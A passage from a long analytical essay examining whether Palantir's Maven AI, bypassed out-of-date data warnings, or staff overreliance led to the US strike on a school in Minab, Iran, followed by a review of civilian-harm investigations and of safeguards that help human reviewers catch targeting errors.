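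The second half is weaker because the sources spoke in March, months before officials told Bloomberg that the site had passed through Maven. Klare reports that senior US officials have also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in this campaign. Software can affect a decision about an old target by ranking it highly or preparing its file so fast that nobody looks at it for long.

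Albergotti is probably right that a program searching for signs of civilian use could have found the school, but none of the reports says that anyone had set Maven to do this before the strike.

Under the usual procedure he describes, such a search could fail to happen. People review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they normally ask for computer vision to compare new and old images in detail. The software therefore looks for changes only after a reviewer becomes suspicious, and a reviewer who sees only the old information has little reason to be. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison at Minab.

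### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior officers. Cohen reports that commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

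According to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's original July story, warning messages in the system for developing targets indicated that the data was years old and needed rechecking. A site with such a message could go on the strike list only if a senior officer approved it. This requirement should have made someone reconsider, but it also let a hurried commander proceed quickly without new evidence.

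If the sources are right, the system correctly flagged the data as old, and somebody dismissed the warning. That would be close to the opposite of automation bias, because commanders would have relied on the system too little.

Overriding the warnings may have been understandable, because if most of the targets with warnings were valid, overriding one would usually have been harmless. Nobody has published how many targets had warnings. A warning about the age of the data doesn't show whether an old base is still a base or now contains a school, which only a recheck can establish.

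Checking the target again would probably have saved the school. CNN found that satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the yard, apparently playing. An analyst who compared such an image with the entry for a naval base should at least have asked for more time.

Commanders could have taken that time more easily here than in many of the earlier cases. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide, whereas the American government chose when this war began, and the target was a fixed building. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from a rush during combat, especially when a country launches the operation by choice. Surprise could still have been valuable against the base as a whole, but it's hard to see how leaving one building off the first day's list would have weakened the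 attack much.

Under the laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch explains. A UN-backed fact-finding mission said that the United States had failed in this duty and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's work and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

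CNN's account rests on three anonymous sources, and Central Command declined to comment. It is unclear from the reports whether a commander read the warning on this site or approved a large batch at once. Another US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is compatible with the bypassed warnings, but it suggests that the commanders' haste was only part of the problem.

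### What staff expected Maven to catch

The officials cited by Bloomberg gave a third explanation, saying that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It remains unclear why they expected this.

This describes an omission error. The staff could have made it just by taking the lack of an alert from Maven as a sign that someone or something had checked the record, even if Maven displayed nothing false.

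It also differs from the omission errors in Skitka's experiment. Her students had an aid that announced most events, so it was natural to count on it for the rest. At Minab, the staff may have been waiting for an alarm that the software didn't have. People can learn that an alarm is unreliable by seeing it fail, but they may not notice that an alarm doesn't exist, because when most targets on a list are correct, the lack of a warning will usually seem right.

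A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that nothing pointed to a fault in Maven itself, that others were responsible for the data, and that checking the intelligence for flaws was not the company's job. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality. They also said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract does.

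Palantir has an obvious interest in this answer, but it may well be true. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who said that AI systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended and that people may have been unable to keep up. Overreliance is still possible, because Maven could have worked exactly as its contract required while its users counted on a check that the contract didn't include.

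After the strike, Palantir reportedly added such a check. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". The person also said the new features had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News.

The change suggests that the staff had been expecting something technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the old version was defective. The new version's value is hard to judge without knowing how many anomalies it found, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

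A program that checked targets would also need the right evidence. If it had re-examined only the MIDB entry and the old imagery, it might have found them consistent, because the contradictory evidence was in the analyst's remarks, in newer images and on the internet. Maven uses more than 150 data inputs, but the reports don't say whether the analyst's tool was one of them.

The evidence for overreliance is the least specific of the three. Officials attributed it to "some" personnel, and no public account describes anyone deciding not to check the Minab file because they assumed Maven would have raised an alert. Overreliance is a plausible explanation of why so many reviewers were confident, but so is the simpler one that they all read the same wrong entry.

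### Can all three explanations be true?

The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg seem at first to conflict. If the system warned that the intelligence was old, it is hard to see why staff would be waiting for Maven to flag it, or how reviewers could have been so confident in a record marked as out of date.

The accounts are compatible if different people saw different things. CNN describes messages in a target-development system that required a senior officer's approval. Bloomberg describes what people who used Maven expected. The reports don't establish whether these were separate systems or parts of the same one, or whether a warning remained visible after an officer overrode it. If it disappeared, later reviewers who opened the file would have seen an approved target with no alerts.

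In that case, each error could have made the next one easier in the following way, although no source has described this exact sequence. Nobody corrected the database, so the school entered the process as part of a base. The age of the data triggered a warning, but a senior officer approved the site anyway. Other staff then saw the approval and no alert from Maven, and assumed that the intelligence was sound.

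The three failures probably did not matter equally. Correcting the database entry would almost certainly have saved the school, whatever Maven's users believed. Obeying the warning would probably have saved it too, since the recheck needed only a recent photograph and some attention. It is harder to predict what would have happened if the staff had trusted Maven less but nothing else had changed. They would have had very little time to find newer evidence themselves, and checking the target database would have reinforced their mistake.

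AI may have contributed more through speed than through any judgment about the site. With Maven, planners could prepare over 1,000 targets in days, and a slower process might have forced them to attack fewer on the first day. But IRGC naval sites were a high priority, so the Minab base could easily have been on a much shorter list. A shorter list would have helped mainly by giving reviewers more time for each target.

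### What Maven and Claude did

The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Early coverage, however, often presented the strike as an attack that AI had chosen.

Officials cited by Bloomberg said that the site was fed into Maven and came out as a recommended target, so Maven probably didn't discover it. "Recommended" could mean that Maven ranked the site, matched it with a weapon, or only displayed a priority that a person had entered. Maven would have had much more influence if it ranked the site than if it only displayed that priority.

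The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model in Maven at the time, is even less clear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the model was used extensively on the battlefield in Iran and did not draw up target lists. Albergotti describes a narrower role for such models, scanning and summarising documents for Maven.

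The source close to Anthropic has a reason to play down the model's role, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. A model could have affected the decision without proposing any targets, for instance by summarising the old record so fluently that it seemed well supported. There is no public evidence that this happened, or that a model invented information about the school.

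Nobody outside the investigation knows what the reviewers saw on their screens. The date of the imagery, a warning that the data was old, or a confidence score could each have changed a reasonable person's decision. A reviewer who approved the target despite seeing a clear "last verified" date would have made a different mistake from one who saw only a marker labelled "IRGC naval facility".

### The unpublished investigation

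The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. A US official told Cohen that the delay was needed to examine the failures further.

Central Command also restricted access to what service members had told the investigators. Cohen's sources complained that this information could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes in the strikes they were still ordering. Commanders needed it urgently if the database's entries for other fixed sites were equally old.

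As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the military's *battle damage assessment* for Minab. In this stage, which normally follows a notable strike, analysts (usually from the DIA) study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented and linked it to the White House's anger over an earlier DIA assessment, which had found less damage to Iran's nuclear sites than Trump had claimed. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The sources disagreed, saying the investigators could have used the DIA's findings as evidence.

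In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth that month to demand answers about civilian casualties in Iran. No news of a release had appeared by late November.

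Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the release of the report. The House version would require the Pentagon to give it to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon called the investigation finished. The Pentagon still described it as ongoing in October, although Bloomberg's sources said it had been nearly complete for months.

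## What do post-incident investigations generally find, and what do they miss?

A published report on Minab would explain only one attack. To find out which mistakes are common, researchers have to compare many attacks, and they rely mostly on the military's records of its own strikes.

The US military examines possible civilian deaths in two stages. A *credibility assessment* decides whether American or allied forces more likely than not killed or injured civilians. A commander may then order an *investigation* to find out why. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), an independent study required by Congress and carried out by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reviewed both stages. It drew on interviews with more than 80 people and a random sample from over 3,000 military files, and concluded that neither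 stage does much to help forces learn from their mistakes.

### Why misidentification is hard to count

Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA, has studied civilian deaths for the military since at least 2010. In an interview quoted in *Larry Lewis*, CNA's page about his work, he describes two main ways attacks kill civilians. Forces may attack a valid target without realising that civilians are nearby, or they may wrongly believe that the target is valid. The second mistake, called *misidentification*, happens when no one catches a wrong nomination.

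Estimates of how common misidentification is differ widely. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of those in Afghanistan. In the military's files on air strikes in Iraq and Syria, it contributed to only 4 per cent of cases.

The 4 per cent comes from The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). The newspaper used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 credibility assessments from September 2014 to January 2018. In 216 of them, the military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 accepted cases, and in 35 they found the exact spot and people who had been there.

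| What went wrong | In the Pentagon's accepted cases | At the sites that reporters visited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon was fired | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |

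One attack can fall into several categories, so the figures add up to more than 100 per cent. The site percentages are probably based on the 35 cases, because 17 and 37 per cent of 35 are almost exactly 6 and 13. Six cases is a small number, and the reporters could only study places where they found somebody to talk to. But the difference is in the direction Lewis expected. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he and a colleague wrote that the military would probably undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground.

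Misidentifications tend to go unnoticed. If a passer-by walks into view after a crew has fired, the crew can see what happened. If the crew mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him, it reports a dead fighter, and the video may contain nothing to contradict the report. Suppose 100 attacks harm civilians, half of them through misidentification, and the military learns of 80 per cent of the other attacks but only 10 per cent of the misidentifications. Its files will then contain 45 cases, of which only 5 (11 per cent) are misidentifications.

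Civilian casualties inside buildings are also easy to miss. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of American operations in Afghanistan in 2010, which found that video from the air had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. They also cite the 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs, which examined 191 accepted incidents from the war against Islamic State. Military sources helped to identify all but 23 of these, yet reports from outside the military accounted for 58 per cent of the casualties. The military usually noticed when one or two people were hit in the open, but often missed families buried in collapsed buildings.

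Lewis also co-wrote the RAND report, and The New York Times interviewed him, so these sources corroborate each other less than they seem to. The reporters' site visits are better evidence, because they did not rely only on the military's files.

Almost all of the assessments also predate Maven's arrival in Iraq and Syria in late 2017, so they describe mistakes people made without it. Later studies that use the same categories may not be able to isolate the effect of AI either. *Mistakes in War* (2024) sorts American targeting errors under almost the same headings as the newspaper, adding errors in judging proportionality. A misidentification would go under the same heading whether it started with a misread photograph, an old database entry or a false detection by software.

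### What investigators leave out

*In Search of Answers*, a joint study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, analysed 228 military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, the research team's article in Just Security, reports that investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in only 21.5 per cent of the incidents and visited the site in 16 per cent. Some made up for this by meeting witnesses elsewhere or asking local people for photographs. The others rarely explained why they hadn't, and commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway.

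Priyanka Motaparthy, who co-wrote the study, told The Intercept (2020) that investigators who ignore physical evidence risk "failing to understand what exactly was hit". What was hit is the main thing an investigator needs to find out when forces have misidentified a target.

The credibility assessments used even less evidence from the ground. According to The New York Times, military officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and they recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the cases they accepted as credible. In many cases, the command that approved a strike also assessed it.

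Some of these gaps were hard to avoid because the United States had few ground troops in Iraq and Syria to protect investigators. But investigators could still have asked aid groups and local journalists what they knew, and McNerney and colleagues found that officials often did too little of this before dismissing a report.

The newspaper found no record of wrongdoing or punishment in any of the assessments. A spokesman for US Central Command replied that an honest mistake made with the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline. But McNerney and colleagues say that several full investigations did recommend discipline, and that service members were apprehensive about them. Both accounts can be right because they mostly concern different documents. A military that uses the same investigation to learn and to punish may do both badly, since people who fear punishment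 have a reason to say less. RAND recommended a separate, standard report for learning.

Even a good investigation may not reach anyone who could use it. Legal offices hold the reports, and people involved in attacks told RAND that they usually never saw the results. Investigators of the 2015 American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz did not consider earlier incidents, so they did not recognise that many of the causes had come up before. In *We Need an Independent Review of Drone Strikes*, published earlier that year, Lewis called for a review across many incidents because similar mistakes kept happening despite promises to learn from single cases.

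Some evidence suggests that such reviews work. Between 2009 and 2012, analysts in Afghanistan repeatedly studied sets of investigations together. McNerney and colleagues, citing Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, credit the resulting changes with reducing both the number and the rate of civilian casualties. Troop numbers and strategy also changed in those years, so the reviews may account for only part of the reduction.

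### How far back should an investigator look?

A reviewer's approval is usually the easiest cause to find, because it comes late in the process and can be traced to a named person. The psychologist James Reason called mistakes by the people operating a system *active failures*. He distinguished them from *latent failures*, which are faults in design, staffing, training or maintenance that may do no harm for years until something else goes wrong. In targeting, a latent failure might be an unfilled analyst position or a screen that doesn't display the date of a photograph.

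The database behind the Minab strike seems to have been poorly maintained. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe a Sky documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that staff regularly warned their superiors about records nobody had reviewed for years. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but he said the agency's leaders considered the existing upkeep acceptable. This is one person's testimony, but if it is accurate, an investigator who looked only at the officers who approved the school as a target would leave many other records unreviewed.

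Latent failures are easy to find, which makes them hard to use as explanations. Every large organisation has unfilled jobs and old records, so anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find some. An investigator who blames bypassed warnings, for example, also needs to know how often commanders bypassed warnings on targets that turned out to be correct. A cause can also be too general to help. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), a second RAND report, on the battle for Raqqa, named conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the major causes of civilian casualties. That is surely true, but it doesn't tell a commander what to check.

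The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about investigators who stop too early. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. A targeteer who had a minute to approve a recommendation could easily be blamed in this way.

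The American files only partly support this, since the newspaper found that nobody had been punished. But a finding of "human error" or "confirmation bias" can still place the cause in an operator's thinking, which reduces the pressure to ask who wrote the procedures.

Blaming the software can also let commanders escape responsibility. Crootof thinks it would be a mistake to blame AI for Minab, because the Pentagon chose the decision process that the software was part of. She points out that nobody can be held criminally liable if nobody acted wilfully, and she proposes compensating victims of accidents without requiring proof of a crime. Woodcock and Dorsey add that AI makes it harder to trace who knew what. They fear that if very fast targeting becomes normal, very little checking will come to seem reasonable.

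These are good reasons to look beyond the software, but nobody can tell whether a program was at fault if investigators never examined it. Airwars found no sign that American investigators had done so in their assessments.

### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Investigators reviewing a mistaken strike already know, for example, that the building was a school. In a 1975 experiment on what psychologists call *hindsight bias*, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

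A case in the New York Times files shows how hard it is to judge the original crew fairly. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces attacked a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. Analysts later watched 17 minutes of grainy footage on a 62-inch high-definition screen and concluded that the object was a child. They had no deadline and presumably had a reason to look for a child. The crew may have missed something obvious, or the child may have been recognizable only under the analysts' conditions.

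Hindsight bias makes the original reviewers look more careless than they were, while a command that investigates itself has an interest in understating any carelessness. There is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out. A fairer test would be to give new analysts the original file, mixed in with files on genuine military targets, without telling them which is which.

### Why failures alone can't give a failure rate

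Suppose investigators study an army's 20 wrong strikes and find that AI helped choose the target in 15. They can't tell from these cases alone whether AI makes mistakes more likely, because that also depends on how often the army used AI in strikes that nobody investigated. If the army carried out 1,000 strikes and used AI in 900, the error rate was 1.7 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. If it used AI in only 500, the rates were 3 per cent and 1 per cent.

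We can learn just as little about human review from failures. If reviewers let 20 wrong targets through and stopped another 180, they missed 10 per cent of the wrong targets. If they stopped only 5, they missed 80 per cent. Nobody investigates a rejected nomination because no strike follows, and the military's files on civilian harm contain no count of the errors that reviewers caught.

The real numbers are also hard to use. According to The New York Times, American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years. Dividing the 216 accepted cases by 50,000 gives 0.4 per cent, but that figure means very little because the newspaper had fewer than half of the assessments for Iraq and Syria and none for Afghanistan, and the assessments themselves missed many deaths.

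### What records would separate the causes?

McNerney and colleagues found that military systems are designed to support decisions as they happen, which makes those decisions hard to reconstruct later. After one strike in Iraq, ten people had to piece together three days of attacks because different levels of command had used different maps and displays. Staff typed some strike logs by hand. When the military replaced a system that stored video, one official had to fly to another country to collect a hard copy of the database. The lead author told Army Times (*Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a 'hot mess'*, 2022) that people saved spreadsheets to various shared drives and compiled the information only on request.

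Using AI adds to the records the military needs to keep. Engineers retrain models and change settings, so an investigator can't reproduce a recommendation from last year unless somebody saved the old model, its settings and its inputs.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Software version, settings and dated inputs | Whether the program misread good data or correctly read an outdated entry |
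| Everything on the reviewer's screen, including warnings and image dates | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the problem |
| The reviewer's judgment before seeing the recommendation | Whether the software changed it |
| Files the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer looked for other evidence |
| Rejected nominations, with reasons | How many errors review stopped |
| Later evidence from outside the strike's chain of command | Whether the target was in fact wrong |

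With these records, the military could test how the machine's error and the analyst's error combined. Suppose it gives the file on a wrong target to 20 analysts without the software's recommendation, and 15 object. It then gives the same file with the recommendation to 20 similar analysts, and only 6 object. Five analysts missed the error without the recommendation and 14 missed it with the recommendation, so roughly nine of the misses come from the interaction between the person and the machine. If hardly anyone had objected in either group, the fault would probably lie in the evidence in the file or in the analysts' training.

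The test would give far better evidence than asking the original reviewer, months later, how much the software affected their decision. It still can't prove why that reviewer approved the target, because they might have been one of the five.

### Attempts in Congress to force disclosure

US law requires a yearly public report on civilian casualties. The Pentagon's latest report mainly covers operations in 2025, so the Iran war should first appear in the next one.

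Members of Congress want the Minab report sooner. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the House provision described earlier, which is part of the annual defence policy bill. Giving the report to a committee would not by itself make it public. The Straits Times reports that the Senate's draft also seeks the release of other civilian-harm investigations, which would be more useful for finding patterns because researchers could compare cases. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October.

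The pressure has come mostly from Democrats, but Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, also said the United States should acknowledge and fix its mistakes. A law could make the Pentagon release its investigators' report, but that wouldn't recover what Maven displayed to the people who approved the school as a target if nobody saved it.

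## Which safeguards make human review catch more errors?

Most safeguards help with only some kinds of mistake, so an army with good records could check where its reviews fail before choosing one. If reviewers approve targets they would have rejected without the software's recommendation, making them commit to a judgment before seeing it might help. This would do little when everyone reads the same outdated entry, as apparently happened at Minab, because they would all commit to the same wrong answer.

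Much of the evidence about reviewers' judgment comes from Romeo and Conti's (2025) review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. It covers 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, including eleven experiments on healthcare and five on national security. The review describes the results without averaging them, so it is more useful for identifying measures that have failed somewhere than for predicting how much a measure would help an army.

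### Evidence from outside the database

The most direct remedy for a common-cause error is a second source that does not draw on the same database. An army could require at least one piece of evidence from outside the target folder, such as a recent photograph or a local map, that shows who uses the site now. Someone would have to trace each piece of evidence to its origin, because three intelligence reports that repeat one database entry are still one source.

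Both arithmetic and past attacks support this rule. In the earlier example with an outdated survey, a fourth reviewer helped only if they had new photographs. A second source could also have exposed the mistakes in Belgrade and Minab.

The main drawback is the time it takes analysts. If a new look takes an hour, 1,000 targets would occupy 25 analysts for five eight-hour days. A government that chooses when to start a war can plan for that work. The rule suits fixed sites much better than a missile launcher that has just left a tunnel. An enemy could also exploit the rule by painting a playground on the roof of a depot, so the second source should prompt a closer look, not settle the question alone.

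An *age limit* makes someone recheck a site even when nobody suspects a problem. The limit should run from the date of the latest evidence about how the site is used. The Minab entry might have passed a limit that ran from the last time someone opened the file, because staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. A runway can probably go longer between checks than a walled compound in a growing town.

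Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. A blocking warning would stay in place until someone added new evidence, so checking the site would be the quickest way to finish the file.

Commanders would still need an exception for urgent threats. They could ask an officer outside the strike's chain of command to lift the block on a strike and record the reason. If that officer lifted hundreds of blocks a week, the army would know the exception had become routine. Staff might also attach any recent photograph, even one obscured by clouds, just to restart the time limit on the evidence. To prevent this, the army could require staff to write on the form what in the new evidence shows who uses the building.

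Dismissible warnings failed at Minab, but that isn't evidence that blocking warnings work. Commanders in a hurry might have responded to a block by raising the age limit on the data.

### Judging the site before seeing the recommendation

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice is meant to prevent anchoring. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Some participants had to ask for the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to give their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, these participants relied on it significantly less than people who saw its advice with a simple explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. When the AI was right, the groups performed about equally well.

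Participants disliked the designs that protected them from errors, because those designs took more mental effort to use. An army that chooses a screen by asking its analysts which one they prefer could therefore end up with one that protects them less.

Other experiments suggest a trade-off in whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw the advice first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that in medical diagnosis, seeing the advice first improved overall accuracy, even though wrong advice had more influence. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, and others trusted the AI too much in later cases because it had agreed with them.

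In targeting, reviewers would need to look at the site before seeing the software's label. The system could show a recent image of the site and its surroundings, have the reviewer record what the place is, and only then reveal that the software has nominated it as a depot. This would take a few minutes per target and require at least one reviewer who had not already seen the file. The recorded answer would also help investigators later. This procedure wouldn't remove the machine's influence, since some people in the aircraft and drone experiments answered first and still switched to wrong answers. It would also be of little use when nothing visible from above shows who is inside.

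A minimum review time can reduce haste. Cao and colleagues (2023) separately varied how long people could study a problem before seeing the AI's answer and how long they had to decide afterwards. A shorter decision time made the AI's answer more influential, while a longer first look encouraged people to trust their own judgment. The effect depended on the task, and people doing spatial reasoning resisted the AI's suggestions better even when rushed. If this holds for targeting, some of the minimum time should come before the recommendation appears.

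Reviewing 1,000 targets for twenty minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 17 hours for each of twenty reviewers. But a reviewer can do something else during those twenty minutes, so reviewers also need a task to complete in that time. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling them that the AI could be wrong made them check more. Emphasising that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect.

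That last result gives some reason to doubt a proposal by Rosen and Anderson-Samways to name one accountable person for each attack in which AI generated or recommended the target. Naming someone would make it easier to assign responsibility afterwards, but it may not make that person check the target more carefully. An officer whose career is at stake may, however, behave differently from a participant in a hiring experiment.

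### Explanations and confidence scores

Explaining the software's recommendations is a popular safeguard because explanations seem to give reviewers something to check. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to the software's recommendations. That helps if the recommendations are sound, but it could also make people more willing to accept wrong ones.

Romeo and Conti review several experiments that found problems of this kind. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark suspicious areas of a scan. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust.

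Changing the amount of detail in an AI's explanations doesn't reliably help people catch its errors. In one study, complex explanations made the advice harder to process. In another, people were most vulnerable to wrong advice when the explanations were simple and gave little information. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tried several formats, and none significantly improved people's ability to spot wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to make decisions more accurate.

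The comparison by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations work better when people learn afterwards whether they were right, which target reviewers seldom do.

To evaluate an explanation, an army should measure separately how it changes acceptance of right and wrong recommendations. Suppose officers accept 70 per cent of right recommendations and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If an explanation raises these to 85 and 45 per cent, the officers trust the software more but are no better at telling good advice from bad. An explanation that gave the date and origin of each piece of evidence might do better than a fluent paragraph about a depot's importance, because a reviewer could check it. Romeo and Conti similarly propose explanations that prompt people to verify the advice themselves, but present this as an untested design idea.

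A confidence score is *calibrated* if the software is right about 90 per cent of the time when it claims 90 per cent confidence. The Air Force's "confidently wrong" program badly needed calibration. Engineers can calibrate a score only by comparing it with verified answers, and they must repeat this when the sensor or terrain changes.

Reviewers may also use an accurate confidence score poorly. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, telling people how uncertain the AI was protected them less from its errors than making them think first. Romeo and Conti report that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not help in a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft.

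A single confidence score can hide the most important uncertainty about a target. The software might give 99 per cent confidence that a building's recorded location is correct but have no recent evidence about who uses it. A reviewer would learn more from separate entries for location and use, with use marked "unknown", than from an average. Kupfer and colleagues found that dashboards with highly condensed information made people check less, although their decisions were not worse.

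### Training people and testing them with planted errors

Training seems to help most when it teaches the underlying job. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds with an AI system. Those specifically trained in wound care were less likely to agree with its false recommendations. People who choose such training may differ in other ways, but Dikmen and Burns (2022) found that giving non-experts knowledge of the subject also made them rely less on wrong predictions. For a targeteer, this probably means learning what a school looks like in satellite images as well as how language models fail.

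The order in which training presents a system's strengths and weaknesses also matters. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors than people who saw the weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated what it could do. A sales demonstration presumably shows the strengths first. Instructors could mix good and bad recommendations from the start, under conditions similar to those in which the unit will use the software.

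At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, called for specialised AI training for targeting and intelligence personnel (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Such training would need to include problems that trigger no alert. Skitka's training reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag), and Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble noticing targets an AI had missed than its false alarms. A course that only warns people to question the AI's output would still leave them likely to overlook what it missed.

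An army can test whether these safeguards work by putting files it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which could reduce the prevalence effect. If 1,000 nominations include 50 wrong ones, adding 50 more raises the share from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

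The results would be imprecise at first. A team that misses 10 of 50 planted errors has a measured miss rate of 20 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent. Even a team that catches all 50 might have a true miss rate of nearly 6 per cent.

The planted errors must also resemble the ones the army is worried about. If every planted file contains a photograph that contradicts the label, reviewers can get a perfect score without looking outside the file. Some files should therefore describe a real school as a barracks, with old images and a consistent database entry, so that only new evidence would reveal the mistake. Because such a file would be extremely dangerous if it reached a live target list, it should exist only in a copy of the system with no connection to weapons, although reviewers who can tell the copy from the real system may be more careful during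 the test.

### People with the power to stop a strike

Red teams and civilian-harm specialists can argue against an attack while others prepare it. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that the Pentagon's specialists sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes.

The commanders' support is the best public evidence that this helped. In early 2025, every commander Hegseth polled opposed eliminating the programme. Central Command warned in a memo that cutting it would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". These officers wanted effective attacks and had worked with the specialists, so their opinion deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how many wrong targets the specialists caught. Crootof cites research showing that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of them succeeded.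 This suggests that care and effectiveness don't always conflict, although better intelligence could have improved both.

Officials told ProPublica that the whole programme cost about $80 million a year before the cuts. That is about 0.007 per cent of the $1.15 trillion that the House's defence bill would authorise for fiscal 2027.

Specialists who can only advise may fail to stop a mistaken attack, just as an intelligence officer's phone calls failed to stop the Belgrade bombing. Giving them the power to halt an attack would prevent this, but it would also delay some sound attacks. A temporary hold would keep the delay short. The specialist could stop a strike on a fixed site until someone obtained a new photograph, and a more senior commander could then use it to decide whether to proceed.

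### Should another AI check the first one?

Some targeting experts hope to reduce errors by adding more AI. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would check each target against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The software could also compare old and new satellite images of every site without a reviewer having to request it.

A program that flags sites that may have become civilian could save analysts a lot of work. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 sites on a target list have become civilian, and the program catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Analysts then have about 58 sites to examine, of which roughly one in seven is civilian. At an hour per site, they need 58 hours instead of 1,000. They still miss the two sites the program didn't flag, and they have to keep taking flags seriously even though most are false.

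Public maps have gaps, and an enemy could add fake schools to them. Looking up individual targets online might also reveal what an army plans to attack, so the army would probably need to download maps of whole regions in advance.

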